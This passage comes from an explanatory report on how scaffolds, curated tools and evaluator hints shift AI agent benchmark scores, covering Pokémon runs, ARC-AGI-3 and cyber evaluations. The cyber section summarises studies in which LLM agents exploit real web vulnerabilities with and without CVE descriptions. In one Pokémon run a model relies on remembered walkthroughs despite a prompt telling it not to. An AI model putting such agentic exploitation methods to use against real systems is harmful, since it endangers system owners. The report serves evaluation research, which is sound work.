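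The effect also depended on the model. GPT-5.5's scores on the same level varied by only 6 points. When planning first, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% on the harder questions, the best result of any combination, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 22.6% on the easier ones.

Scaffolds can also reverse which of two models scores higher on coding tasks. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers by running the papers' code. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) corrected errors in the benchmark and ran several models in several scaffolds on its 39 tasks.

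| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI (OpenAI's coding agent) | 94.9% | – |
| Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) | – | 92.3% |
| OpenCode | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| CORE-Agent | 51.3% | 100% |

Someone who had seen only the bottom row would conclude that Opus 4.6 was nearly twice as good at this work. In OpenCode, the two models differed by one task. (The amount of reasoning that the models did also varied between some of these runs, so the scaffold may not explain every difference.)

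Changing the scaffold can affect an agent's cost rather than its accuracy. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* and found that, in the most extreme cases, a different scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. They add that scaffolds built for one benchmark may be overfitted to it.

None of these gaps shows by itself that the higher score is inflated. Starace's planner and rater are the same model with different instructions, and they never see the answers. If a company sold a product that worked this way, 84% would be the relevant score, and 56% would understate the product's performance by the elicitation gap. For a product that runs the simple loop, 84% would be too high, even though the agent had no privileged information. Gundlach and colleagues recommend testing with the scaffold that people will use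 if the aim is to predict performance in use, and taking the best result from several scaffolds if the aim is to find a model's maximum ability.

To decide whether part of a scaffold is privileged, an evaluator needs to know what went into it. Scaffolds written for a particular game and high-level tools made for one type of network attack are the hardest to judge, because they can contain much of a solution without containing the answer.

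### Companies curate tools too

Companies also choose tools and write instructions for their agents, so a benchmark that supplies a tidy environment could be more realistic than one that supplies a thousand tools. The best evidence for this comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 agents in use or in pilot trials. It found that 79% relied on prompts written by hand and 68% let the agent take at most ten steps before a person intervened. Organisations deliberately gave up some capability in exchange for control.

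This makes curated tool lists plausible and is a reason not to treat the score with 1,168 tools as the true one. But these figures describe prompts and workflows, not the length of tool lists. Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks, and warn against reading the percentages as fixed estimates. Agents have become much more capable since then, and companies may now allow them more freedom.

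The defence also treats two kinds of curation as the same. A company chooses tools before it knows what customers will ask, whereas the benchmarks' shortest lists are chosen for each task by someone who knows how to solve it. In EvoHarnessBench's customer-service tasks, the catalogue had 61 tools and an average task needed about 10. A company could reasonably give its customer-service agent all 61, but it would need software to pick the right 10 for each request. That software would sometimes be wrong, as DynamicMCPBench's search program was for more than half the tasks when it offered eight tools.

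If a product includes such software, a fair test includes it too, along with its mistakes. Likewise, if a coding assistant automatically sends the model whatever file the programmer has open, the test should include that file, whether or not it contains the bug. Kamiński and colleagues offer test-building software that companies can run on their own servers. They recommend that evaluators publish every pass rate with a list of the tools the agent was offered and an explanation of how those tools were selected.

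## Pokémon runs with game data read from memory

In 2025, finishing a Pokémon game became an informal measure of how well AI agents could handle long tasks. In these role-playing games, the player explores towns, forests and caves, trains a team of creatures and earns badges by beating "gym leaders". A full run takes many thousands of decisions. The best-known agents had help from scaffolds that read facts such as the player's position from the memory of the emulator, the program that runs an old console game on a modern computer.

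In February 2025, Anthropic showed how far Claude had got in Pokémon Red, according to TechRadar's *Google's Gemini AI Is now a Pokémon Master*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had worked through a small part of the game in about 35,000 actions. Its predecessor had never left the starting location, according to *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026). An Anthropic employee, David Hershey, streamed Claude's attempts live. On 28 March, an independent developer, Joel Zhang, began a similar stream of Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue, which is almost the same game. By mid-April, Gemini was nearly twice as far through the story as Claude, after about 68,000 actions compared with Claude's 215,000. Gemini finished the game in May, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, shared a clip of the victory.

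### Two scaffolds side by side

Both agents received screenshots, but the rest of their help differed. The table shows the two scaffolds as of spring 2025. It draws on Karten and colleagues' comparison, the developer's account in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), and *Research Notes*, in which an anonymous experimenter describes running several models on Pokémon Red.

| | Claude | Gemini | What it replaces |
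|---|---|---|---|
| Data from the emulator's memory | Location, state of the team | Position, state of the team, nearby objects | Perception |
| Coordinate grid | Drawn on the screenshot | Drawn on the screenshot | Perception |
| Passable tiles | Coloured marks on the screenshot | Data on each tile's type and whether the player can cross it | Perception |
| Map of explored areas | None | A text map that fills in as Gemini explores | Memory and perception |
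| Path-finding | A tool that walks to any chosen spot on the screen | A second copy of Gemini that works out a route | Planning |
| Record of earlier play | Summaries and notes in files | Summaries about every 100 actions, plus a list of goals | Memory |
| Critic | A second copy of Claude | A second copy of Gemini, every 25 turns | Planning |
| Developer's changes | Mostly before the stream | Throughout the first run | Any of these |

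In a forest maze, an unaided agent has to tell the trees from the path, remember which turnings were dead ends and plan a route. Marks for passable tiles show the agent where it can walk, and the map removes much of the need to remember dead ends. Claude's navigation tool could find routes, but only to places already on the screen. Gemini's path-finder could plan longer routes, but it was the same model with a different prompt and had to find them by reasoning.

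Gemini needed the extra data because it "struggled to utilize the raw pixels of the Game Boy screen directly", in the words of a Google report quoted in *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025).

Only some of this help is privileged. Any product could include a critic, a summary or a second copy of the model. The data from memory is privileged if the claim is about an agent that plays from the screen, as a person does. Gemini's other specialist, a copy of the model prompted to solve boulder puzzles, falls in between. It received no solutions, but the developer added it because he knew Victory Road, a cave late in the game, contained such puzzles.

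### Why Gemini's lead settled so little

Gemini's faster progress could have come from the model, the map, the tile data or the developer's changes, and nobody had run either model with the other's scaffold. Each stream was also a single long run, in which bad luck could add days. Action counts were hard to compare because one project's "action" could contain more button presses than another's. Karten and colleagues note that Pokémon projects reported "steps", "actions" and "turns" without shared definitions.

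The developer asked viewers not to treat his stream as a benchmark and said he wanted to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools. He described all but one of his interventions as general improvements. The exception was telling Gemini to talk to a certain character twice to get a key.

According to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a second run used the same scaffold throughout and finished in 406.5 hours, about half the time of the first. This is good evidence that the finished system could complete the game without a developer adjusting it during the run. It is weaker evidence of how much the scaffold's improvements helped, because the second run also used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

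When viewers asked whether the map was cheating, the developer answered that people build mental maps as they play, and that the map made up for language models not yet being able to do so on their own. This defence is reasonable if the aim is to find out what Gemini could do once its weak vision and memory had been dealt with. But a person's mental map comes from looking at the screen and can be wrong. The emulator's memory records exactly where the walls are, so the map spared Gemini from having to see them as well as remember them.

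### Several models on one scaffold

*Research Notes* tested Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on nearly the same scaffold, adapted from a basic version that Hershey had released. All three models were bad at reading the screen, even with coloured marks on the tiles. In the first room, they usually mistook a bed or a plant for the staircase and headed for it, then wandered for 50 to 70 actions before stumbling on the real one. They made up a location when no label gave them one, and even with the label they sometimes argued that it must be wrong, until the experimenter stated in the prompt that it came from the game's memory and that they had to trust it.

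No model was clearly the best. Gemini's vision was slightly better than Claude's, but Claude abandoned mistaken beliefs more quickly. O3 once spent hundreds of actions in the bedroom treating the bed as a staircase, but it also had some of the most impressive stretches of play.

The experimenter could not make the scaffolds identical without putting one model at a disadvantage. O3 did not reliably read game data returned by a tool call, so the experimenter moved the data into an ordinary message. Claude had a navigation tool but hardly used it, so a list of available tools would have overstated how much help Claude received.

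*Orak* (2025), a benchmark of several video games, clearly ranked models on Pokémon Red. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3, DeepSeek-R1 75.0, Claude 3.7 63.9 and GPT-4o 38.9. The agents could play from text alone, and adding images raised GPT-4o's score only to 41.7. The ranking therefore mostly reflects how well the models used a written description of the game, and little of the visual work that had held them back in *Research Notes*.

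### Raw screens in 2025

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) removed nearly all the help. Agents played ten games using only the raw screen, a description of the controls and objectives, and their own notes. The rules banned overlays, data from the game's memory and human intervention. The score was the share of each game completed, judged by the last checkpoint the agent reached.

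The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 0.48%. Each reached a single checkpoint, in *Kirby's Dream Land*. In Pokémon Crystal, GPT-4o completed 0.9%, and the other six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored zero.

Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues attribute the contrast with Gemini's victory in Pokémon Blue to their stricter rules. The help Gemini received probably explains much of it, but the difference of nearly 100 points doesn't measure the assistance gap, because the games were different and the benchmark stopped runs that were making too little progress, whereas Gemini's stream had continued for hundreds of hours. A score of zero also meant only that the agent had not reached the first checkpoint.

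A second version of the benchmark gave another kind of help by pausing the game while the model was thinking. The best average rose to 1.6%, but this version had only three games. For Claude and Gemini, the entire rise came from averaging the score for the same *Kirby* checkpoint over three games instead of ten. The researchers saw better play when the game paused, but the checkpoints were too far apart to capture most of the improvement.

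### A standard test

Karten and colleagues designed a benchmark to make such runs comparable. It covers the opening of Pokémon Emerald, up to the first gym leader, and is divided into 15 milestones. They describe every agent by the information it receives, its tools, its memory, its feedback and any extra training. The game keeps running while the agent thinks, so slow reasoning uses up time.

Five models ran on the same scaffold. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. An average human player needed 1 hour 22 minutes. Without a scaffold, the models completed effectively 0% of the route. General coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI also struggled to keep track of their progress, even with tools for reading the game's state and finding paths.

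The shared scaffold supplied a map and a path-finding program, so the five models' times are assisted scores.

An entry in the accompanying competition shows how hard it is to remove every kind of help. The team Deepest gave its agent no map from the game's memory, and its path-finder could use only tiles the agent had already seen. The agent reached the first badge in 649 steps, the fewest of any team that finished. But it also had pictures of buildings it had to find and a guidebook that told it where to go next and which starting creature would do well against the first gym leader. Speedrunners use guides too, so the guidebook is fair for a claim about playing Emerald fast, but it would be privileged help for a claim about exploring an unfamiliar game.

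### Fable 5 and the screenshots

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red, with "a minimal, vision-only harness". According to the caption of a time-lapse video of the full run, the model used raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game's state. Earlier Claude models had struggled even with helpful tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had needed an overlay to make sense of the game's pixel art, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*.

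Anthropic named the help it had removed but published few details of what remained. Qingze Hu, who tried to repeat the result in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, found no published code, step count, cost or number of attempts. Such details matter because a run called "vision-only" may still use other game data. Of the nine open-source Pokémon scaffolds Hu examined, only one showed the model nothing but screenshots, and some that supposedly relied on the screen also read coordinates from the emulator's memory.

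Hu's own scaffold gave Fable 5 one screenshot per turn, a tool for pressing buttons and a notepad. Every 20 turns, the model summarised its history, and the scaffold discarded the old images. The game did not pause. Fable 5 played a Chinese fan translation of FireRed and won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40.

This confirms that Fable 5 could make real progress from screenshots, but it does not confirm the full victory, because the run stopped at 2,000 turns, about a tenth of the way through the main story. Hu estimates that finishing would take tens of thousands of turns and cost a few thousand dollars or less, and describes finishing as a matter of budget. The estimate depends on a steady pace, but the caves and mazes that held up earlier agents come later in the game. Hu also made only one run.

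### The walkthrough in the model

In Hu's run, Fable 5 also had help from its training, in which it had evidently learned much of FireRed's story. Many online guides cover that story. The logs show that, 141 turns before the game introduced "Oak's Parcel", the model wrote in its notes that it had to collect the item, even though the prompt had told it not to rely on remembered knowledge of Pokémon.

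Hu then tried the same scaffold on games that the model knew less well. In Pokémon Crystal, Fable 5 failed to get past an early route in 763 turns. In *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu reports a 2,000-turn run on a fan-made game released in January 2026, for which the model had probably seen no guide. The model covered what would take a person 40 to 60 minutes to play, compared with 2.5 to 3 hours in FireRed. Its written reasoning contained the word "blocked" 905 times, up from 264.

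Hu also compares the share of each game completed, about 10% of FireRed against 1% of the fan-made game, which exaggerates the effect because the fan-made game is much longer. Playing time, which differs by a factor of about three, is a fairer comparison. Hu acknowledges that a harder map may explain part of that difference too, and plans to rearrange FireRed's own map while keeping its appearance.

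Walkthroughs that a model remembers from training aren't privileged scaffolding, because the model has that knowledge in any task. But they make FireRed a poor test of how an agent would explore a new environment. To test that, evaluators need unfamiliar games, such as those in ARC-AGI-3.

### An assistance gap has a date

The help that Gemini's developer supplied in 2025 addressed weaknesses of the models at the time. About a year later, Fable 5 finished a similar game without it. The change was gradual. Hu recounts that when Claude Opus 4.7 finally beat Pokémon Red in 2026, its scaffold had a new tool for zooming in on the screen but no longer had the critic or many of the visual hints.

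In March 2026, Karten and colleagues called a scaffold with modules for perception, memory, planning and action "a prerequisite for any progress". Fable 5's victory three months later shows that at least one model no longer needed wall locations read from the game's memory. It does not show that models can do without a scaffold altogether, because a full playthrough is too long to fit in a model's context window and almost certainly required notes or summaries.

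An assistance gap therefore applies only to the model it was measured on. Fable 5 might still play faster with a map, but neither Anthropic nor Hu has published that comparison. Subtracting a 2025 model's gap from a 2026 model's assisted score would probably understate what the newer model could do alone.

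## ARC-AGI-3: strategies built into the scaffold, and a scaffold that hid ability

An agent that plays Pokémon may remember walkthroughs from its training. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, avoids this by using puzzle games that the foundation's studio invented. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal itself. Some developers built scaffolds that did part of the reasoning for the model, and the official set-up hid much of what one model could do.

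### How the games and the scoring work

The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games shown on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the agent can press up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell, and the game waits until it acts. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures. The agent has to try things out, notice what changes, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the agent has learned so far.

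Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. Of the 135 games it chose, 25 are public. Another 55 are "semi-private" because ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models and so has to send them through the companies' servers. It keeps the remaining 55 fully private and uses them for a prize competition.

The score compares the number of actions the agent took with the number people took. It adapts SPL, the measure that gives navigation robots less credit for roundabout routes:

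level score = min(1.15, human actions / agent's actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median among the people who finished the level. If that figure is 10 actions and the agent takes 20, the agent scores 25% for the level. If it takes 50, it scores 4%, and the official test stops it there. An unfinished level scores 0, and later levels have more weight than earlier ones. An agent that finished every level with twice the human number of actions would score only 25% overall, so the score is not the share of games won. Thinking and running code don't count as actions, so an agent can write its own copy of a game and try a thousand moves there without using any actions.

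At release, the best model on the semi-private games was Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%.

### Why the organisers excluded scaffolds

Those models had no tools and a prompt of five short sentences telling them they were playing a game and should try to win. ARC Prize kept purpose-built scaffolds off its official leaderboard to measure how well the model handles a new problem, rather than the ingenuity of the people who prepared it. François Chollet, a co-founder, argued that ordinary people can play the games without instructions or tools, so a truly general AI should need no special help either, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

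The technical report distinguishes two ways a designer's knowledge can affect a score. A designer who has seen a particular game can build its solution into the scaffold, while one who knows only the format can still add strategies that suit such games in general or choose tools that happen to fit them.

ARC Prize demonstrated the more blatant way by building a scaffold that replays moves people had made in the public games. Its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a separate list for scaffolds, has an entry called "Human Intelligence Harness" with a score of 95.3%. This is probably the same scaffold, although the technical report gives its score as 100%. ARC Prize used it to show that a near-perfect score on the public games can come entirely from people, whose recorded moves would be useless on a hidden game.

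### 97.1% on one game and 0% on another

Before the launch, the foundation also worked with researchers who were building more general scaffolds. A team at Duke University let the model run Python code to search its record of past moves, so it didn't have to keep every grid in its context. The team developed this scaffold on three games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), and the model solved all three about as efficiently as people did. ARC Prize then tried the scaffold on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen.

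On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the scaffold and 97.1% with it. On BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the scaffold. The comparison in the technical report covers only these two games, and the report doesn't state the number of runs.

The Duke team's scaffold transferred to one new game, TR87, and failed on another. By the report's own account, the scaffold's designers had seen neither game, and TR87 was not one of the three they had used. The report nonetheless concludes that success on seen games does not carry over to unseen ones, and The Decoder described the 97.1% on TR87 as a result on a "known" environment.

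The team's self-reported score of 50.2% on all 25 public games, listed on the community leaderboard, also suggests that some of the scaffold's success transferred. Perfect play on the three development games would contribute only 12 percentage points, so most of the score came from other games, though the team may have adjusted the scaffold after seeing them. The two-game comparison is good evidence that a hand-written scaffold can fail without warning on the next game, but weak evidence that such scaffolds work only on games their designers know.

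The TR87 result indicates that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and use the controls, as *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges, so its 0.0% without the scaffold was not due to an inability to see or operate the game.

### General scaffolds on public and hidden games

Developers report their own scores on the ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard, and all of those scores come from the public games. The table compares five public-game scores, four from the leaderboard and one from a research paper about executable world models, with the winning score from the 2026 prize competition, which used hidden games.

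| Scaffold | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, with memory and code execution | Public | 5.2% |
| Continual Harness, which rewrites its own instructions and skills | Public | 20.5% |
| Executable world model, with GPT-5.5 | Public | 58.1% |
| Retrodict, which checks each theory against past moves | Public | 99.9% |
| Tycho, which can build and test a model of the game | Public | 100% |
| Tufa Labs' competition entry | Hidden | 72.6% |

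The scaffolds ran with different models and at different times, so the range from 5.2% to 100% doesn't measure the effect of the scaffolds alone.

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes one of these systems. The agent writes a Python program that imitates the game, checks whether it reproduces everything the agent has observed, simplifies it, and uses it to plan the next moves. With GPT-5.5, this method fully solved 15 of the 25 games. The developers gave the agent no information about particular games, but they did choose this procedure, which suits games with exact rules. The agent also had broad access to the computer it ran on, and the paper describes leaks in earlier versions of the scaffold, which the developers later closed.

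ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model a verified score of 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, but two companies have reported near-perfect scores with it. NVIDIA says its AVO system raised the model's score from 30% to 100%. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model completed every level with basic tools for searching and editing files, and the developers published their code.

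The verified 30.16% came from the semi-private games, which outside developers cannot normally run. NVIDIA and Strands almost certainly used the public games, so their before-and-after comparisons change the games as well as the scaffold. There is no reliable way to adjust for this, because descriptions of the games' relative difficulty conflict. In April, the technical report described the hidden games as much harder than the public ones, but ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. The scaffolds probably account for much of a 70-point rise, but developers could study the public games while they worked, which may also have raised their scores.

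The competition result is better evidence of transfer. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. All the winning solutions can run offline, without calling a commercial model over the internet. For an earlier milestone prize, Tufa Labs used Qwen 3.6, a model with 27 billion parameters. According to ARC Prize, the team found that the model did worse with hand-crafted tools and better when it could improvise. The winning score shows that a system prepared for this kind of game can cope with games its makers have never seen, but not how it would do on other kinds of problem.

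### The reasoning that the official set-up discarded

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. This puzzled its developers at OpenAI, since the same model had finished Pokémon FireRed from screenshots. They looked at its attempts and found two problems with the official set-up, which they describe in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

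The first problem was that the set-up deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Suppose the model works out on its twelfth move that pushing a blue block opens a gate. Unless it states this in its visible reply, which is kept, it will later see that it pushed the block but not why, and will have to work out the rule again.

The set-up also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold at most 42 grids. People take about 50 actions on the sixth level of vc33, so an agent that took as many would have lost the start of the level from its history before finishing it.

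OpenAI reran the public games on GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next. Compaction summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

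The elicitation gap was therefore 25.0 points. The 7.8% score can't be used to calculate this gap because it comes from a different set of games than the 38.3% score. OpenAI's post doesn't give a separate score for each setting, so the contribution of each is unknown. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games, so 38.3% is closer to the average human score than it looks.

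Neither setting contains information about the games, and any customer can turn them on. They count as ordinary scaffolding when the claim is about ChatGPT, Codex or a product built with the same features. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but its explanation is specific enough to check, and ARC Prize later found a larger effect with a newer model.

### The organisers' response

Chollet largely accepted the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out scaffolds that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but considered general settings available to every customer "fair game". He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if each company's model ran with different settings, but thought this acceptable as long as the settings and the cost were clearly reported.

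However, the headline claim that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Opus 5 was premature. It compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones, and only GPT-5.6 Sol had the two new settings. Part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* introduced two labelled categories. In the Standard category, every model has the same minimal interface and decides which notes to carry forward, but its private reasoning does not survive between requests. In the Provider Adapter category, the software passes that reasoning back to the model with each request, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and uses the provider's own compaction for long conversations. Neither category supplies rules, hints or solutions.

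ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games both ways, at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The adapter was also cheaper at every effort level. At high effort, its run cost about $19,000, compared with $41,000 in the Standard set-up. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run, so small differences within a column mean little, but chance is very unlikely to explain gaps of 36 to 80 points.

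In the bottom row, Astra oddly did twice as well in the Standard set-up with no reasoning effort as with a little. Perhaps it put more of its thinking into its visible notes, which the Standard set-up keeps. The 61.5-point gain in that row is also odd, because the model may have had little or no private reasoning to retain. If so, most of the gain must have come from how the adapter handled the rest of the conversation. The published results don't show whether either explanation is right.

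With the adapter, Astra at max effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, a remarkable result for a benchmark on which every model had scored below 1% six months earlier. But many news reports exaggerated the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. They compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% in the Standard set-up, as TNW had done in its own launch coverage. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard set-up, about 55 points more than Sol, and the adapter added the other 37.

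### The latest verified scores

By late November 2026, the leading models scored at or near the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%. Less powerful models still scored much lower, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44%, Grok 4.7 at 10.05% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%.

These scores are much stronger evidence than a developer's own result on the public games, because ARC Prize ran the tests and developers could not prepare for the individual games. But the list doesn't show which set-up produced each score. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the Provider Adapter to reach 100%. A fair comparison of two models on the list requires knowing the set-up for each, since the choice changed GPT-6 Astra's score by at least 36 points.

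### A comparable model or a working product?

The Standard set-up is useful because it holds the interface constant. If every company supplied its own memory system, a higher score could reflect better memory software rather than a better model. The Standard score may also be more relevant to the customers who use models through simple interfaces that drop the reasoning.

But the same interface does not handicap every model equally. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so deleting it after each move could hurt them more than a model that habitually writes its thoughts in its replies. The comparison with people is also uneven, because human testers could remember their reasoning between moves, even though ARC Prize's policy is to give human and AI test-takers the same procedure as far as possible.

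The idea of a bare model is also hard to define. *momom2's Shortform*, a forum post critical of the benchmark, likens excluding scaffolds to forbidding chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons step by step before answering. *ARC-AGI-3* itself says that outside researchers first added chain-of-thought to a model and OpenAI later built it into one. It expects other general ideas to follow the same path. ARC Prize also can't see everything a company runs behind its interface, so a model tested without tools may still be using some.

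These objections don't justify relying on scores from tailored scaffolds. The replay scaffold is an extreme case, but a few well-chosen instructions can also give a model an approach to a game that it would otherwise have to discover. Developers may call such a scaffold general because its core would work for other tasks. In the discussion *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, someone who had worked on early versions of the software behind one entry wrote that the software was not specific to any application, but that the interfaces people connect to it are. An evaluator would need to examine both the software and the interfaces.

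When GPT-6 Astra played in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game and later added programs for combat and moving guards. These strategies came from the model rather than the scaffold, and a customer whose product included a code sandbox could expect the same behaviour. ARC Prize still treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

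Chollet's distinction between features made for the benchmark and features available to every customer is more useful than a ban on all scaffolds, because it allows retained reasoning while excluding the replay of human moves. Scaffolds that make the agent write a program of the game are harder to classify. They don't rely on facts about any particular game, and hidden games can test whether the method works on new ones. However, every ARC-AGI-3 game has fixed rules and a definite goal, so a short program can imitate it exactly. To support a claim about less predictable work, such as dealing with customers, developers would need to test the same scaffold on that work.

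## Cyber evaluations that describe the flaw or supply the steps

In a cybersecurity evaluation, an agent tries to break into a copy of a vulnerable system in a closed environment. The evaluators know what the flaw is and how to exploit it, so they must decide how much to tell the agent. They may describe the flaw, ask a series of leading questions, or supply software that carries out the difficult steps. Real attackers have some of this kind of help, but some could only come from an evaluator.

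### One-day and zero-day flaws

People who find a flaw in widely used software usually report it to the developer, who writes a patch. Many flaws then get a short public description in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) database. A one-day flaw is already public, but the owner of a particular system hasn't yet patched it. A zero-day flaw is one the owner doesn't know about.

Real attackers carry out both one-day and zero-day attacks. Organisations often install patches late, and in the meantime anyone can read the public description of the flaw. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the 2017 breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax, in which the attackers used a flaw that had been public for two months. A zero-day attacker has to find the flaw without a description, but the victim has no patch to install. Supplying the description is therefore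 realistic in a test of one-day attacks but is privileged help in a test of zero-day attacks.

Evaluators usually simulate a zero-day attack by taking a published flaw and withholding its description. This works only if the model didn't learn about the flaw in training. Even then, the agent has an advantage over a real attacker because it can assume that the system has a flaw the evaluators know how to exploit.

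### GPT-4 with and without the description

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 15 real flaws in open-source software, with five attempts at each. Given the public descriptions of the flaws, GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%). Without the descriptions, it exploited one (7%). Nine other models and two conventional vulnerability scanners exploited none.

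The assistance gap of 80 points, from 7% without the descriptions to 87% with them, is too large to be chance, but neither figure is precise. A second success without the descriptions would have doubled the 7%. The 87% counts a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts worked, and only 40% of individual attempts did. The best of five is a reasonable measure for an attacker who can keep trying, though on a real system the failed attempts might alert somebody.

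Fang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them, but without the descriptions it also had trouble exploiting the flaws it found. It identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases and exploited only one of those five. At the 87% success rate it achieved with the descriptions, it would have exploited about four. The descriptions may have contained details that helped with the attack itself. The agent also tended to stick to one type of attack, and Fang and colleagues suspected that it was running out of room in its context window.

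A better scaffold recovered some of the performance lost when the descriptions were removed. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a planner that explored each website and specialist agents that each tried one type of attack. Without descriptions, this team exploited 42% of 14 web flaws within five attempts. The paper's ratios imply that it exploited six flaws, while the earlier agent exploited about three without descriptions and 11 with them. The 7% in the first study was therefore probably due in part to an elicitation gap.

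The specialists also had a few documents about their type of attack, which any attacker could collect. Their prompts were less neutral because the researchers added whatever each task required, such as a user account. An account is privileged help only if the attacker couldn't sign up for one on the site.

### A description that got in the way

Zhu and colleagues treated the score with descriptions as an upper bound, since that agent has strictly more information. Their next benchmark showed that more information can lead to a lower score. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025), in *CVE-Bench*, ran GPT-4o in three scaffolds on 40 critical flaws in web applications. The best result in five attempts was 13% without descriptions and 25% with them, or about five flaws and ten. (The paper's introduction gives the 13% as the one-day result, but its results section and conclusion both give 25%.)

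One general-purpose scaffold, AutoGPT, did better without the descriptions. The benchmark counts an attack as successful if it achieves any of eight outcomes, such as logging in as the administrator, whichever flaw the agent uses. Some applications had easier flaws than the one described, and Zhu and colleagues found that AutoGPT exploited these when it had no description. In a payroll program, for example, it got in through the login form, which was easier to attack than the page the description named. The descriptions had apparently drawn AutoGPT away from the easier flaws.

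The headline 12-point difference is between the best scaffold in each setting, so it may not be the assistance gap of any single scaffold. AutoGPT can't have scored the 25% reached with descriptions, because it did worse with them than without them, and no scaffold scored above 13% without them.

### More clues, higher scores

Newer tests offer several levels of help. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has one set of tasks built from 15 web applications with 110 known flaws and another built from eight simulated company networks with 156 machines. At the lowest level, the agent receives only an address. At the next, it learns which pages have flaws in a web task, or gets a map of the network in a network task. At the highest, it also learns the type of each web flaw, or gets the CVE numbers and other hints about weaknesses in the network.

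GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, had the best scores. With more concrete hints, its success rate rose from 16.1% to 33.0% on the web tasks and from 31.7% to 46.3% on the networks. Just naming the vulnerable pages raised web scores by as much as 21.8 points. Without that information, agents mostly stayed on the obvious pages. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions from the starting page but only 11% of those six away.

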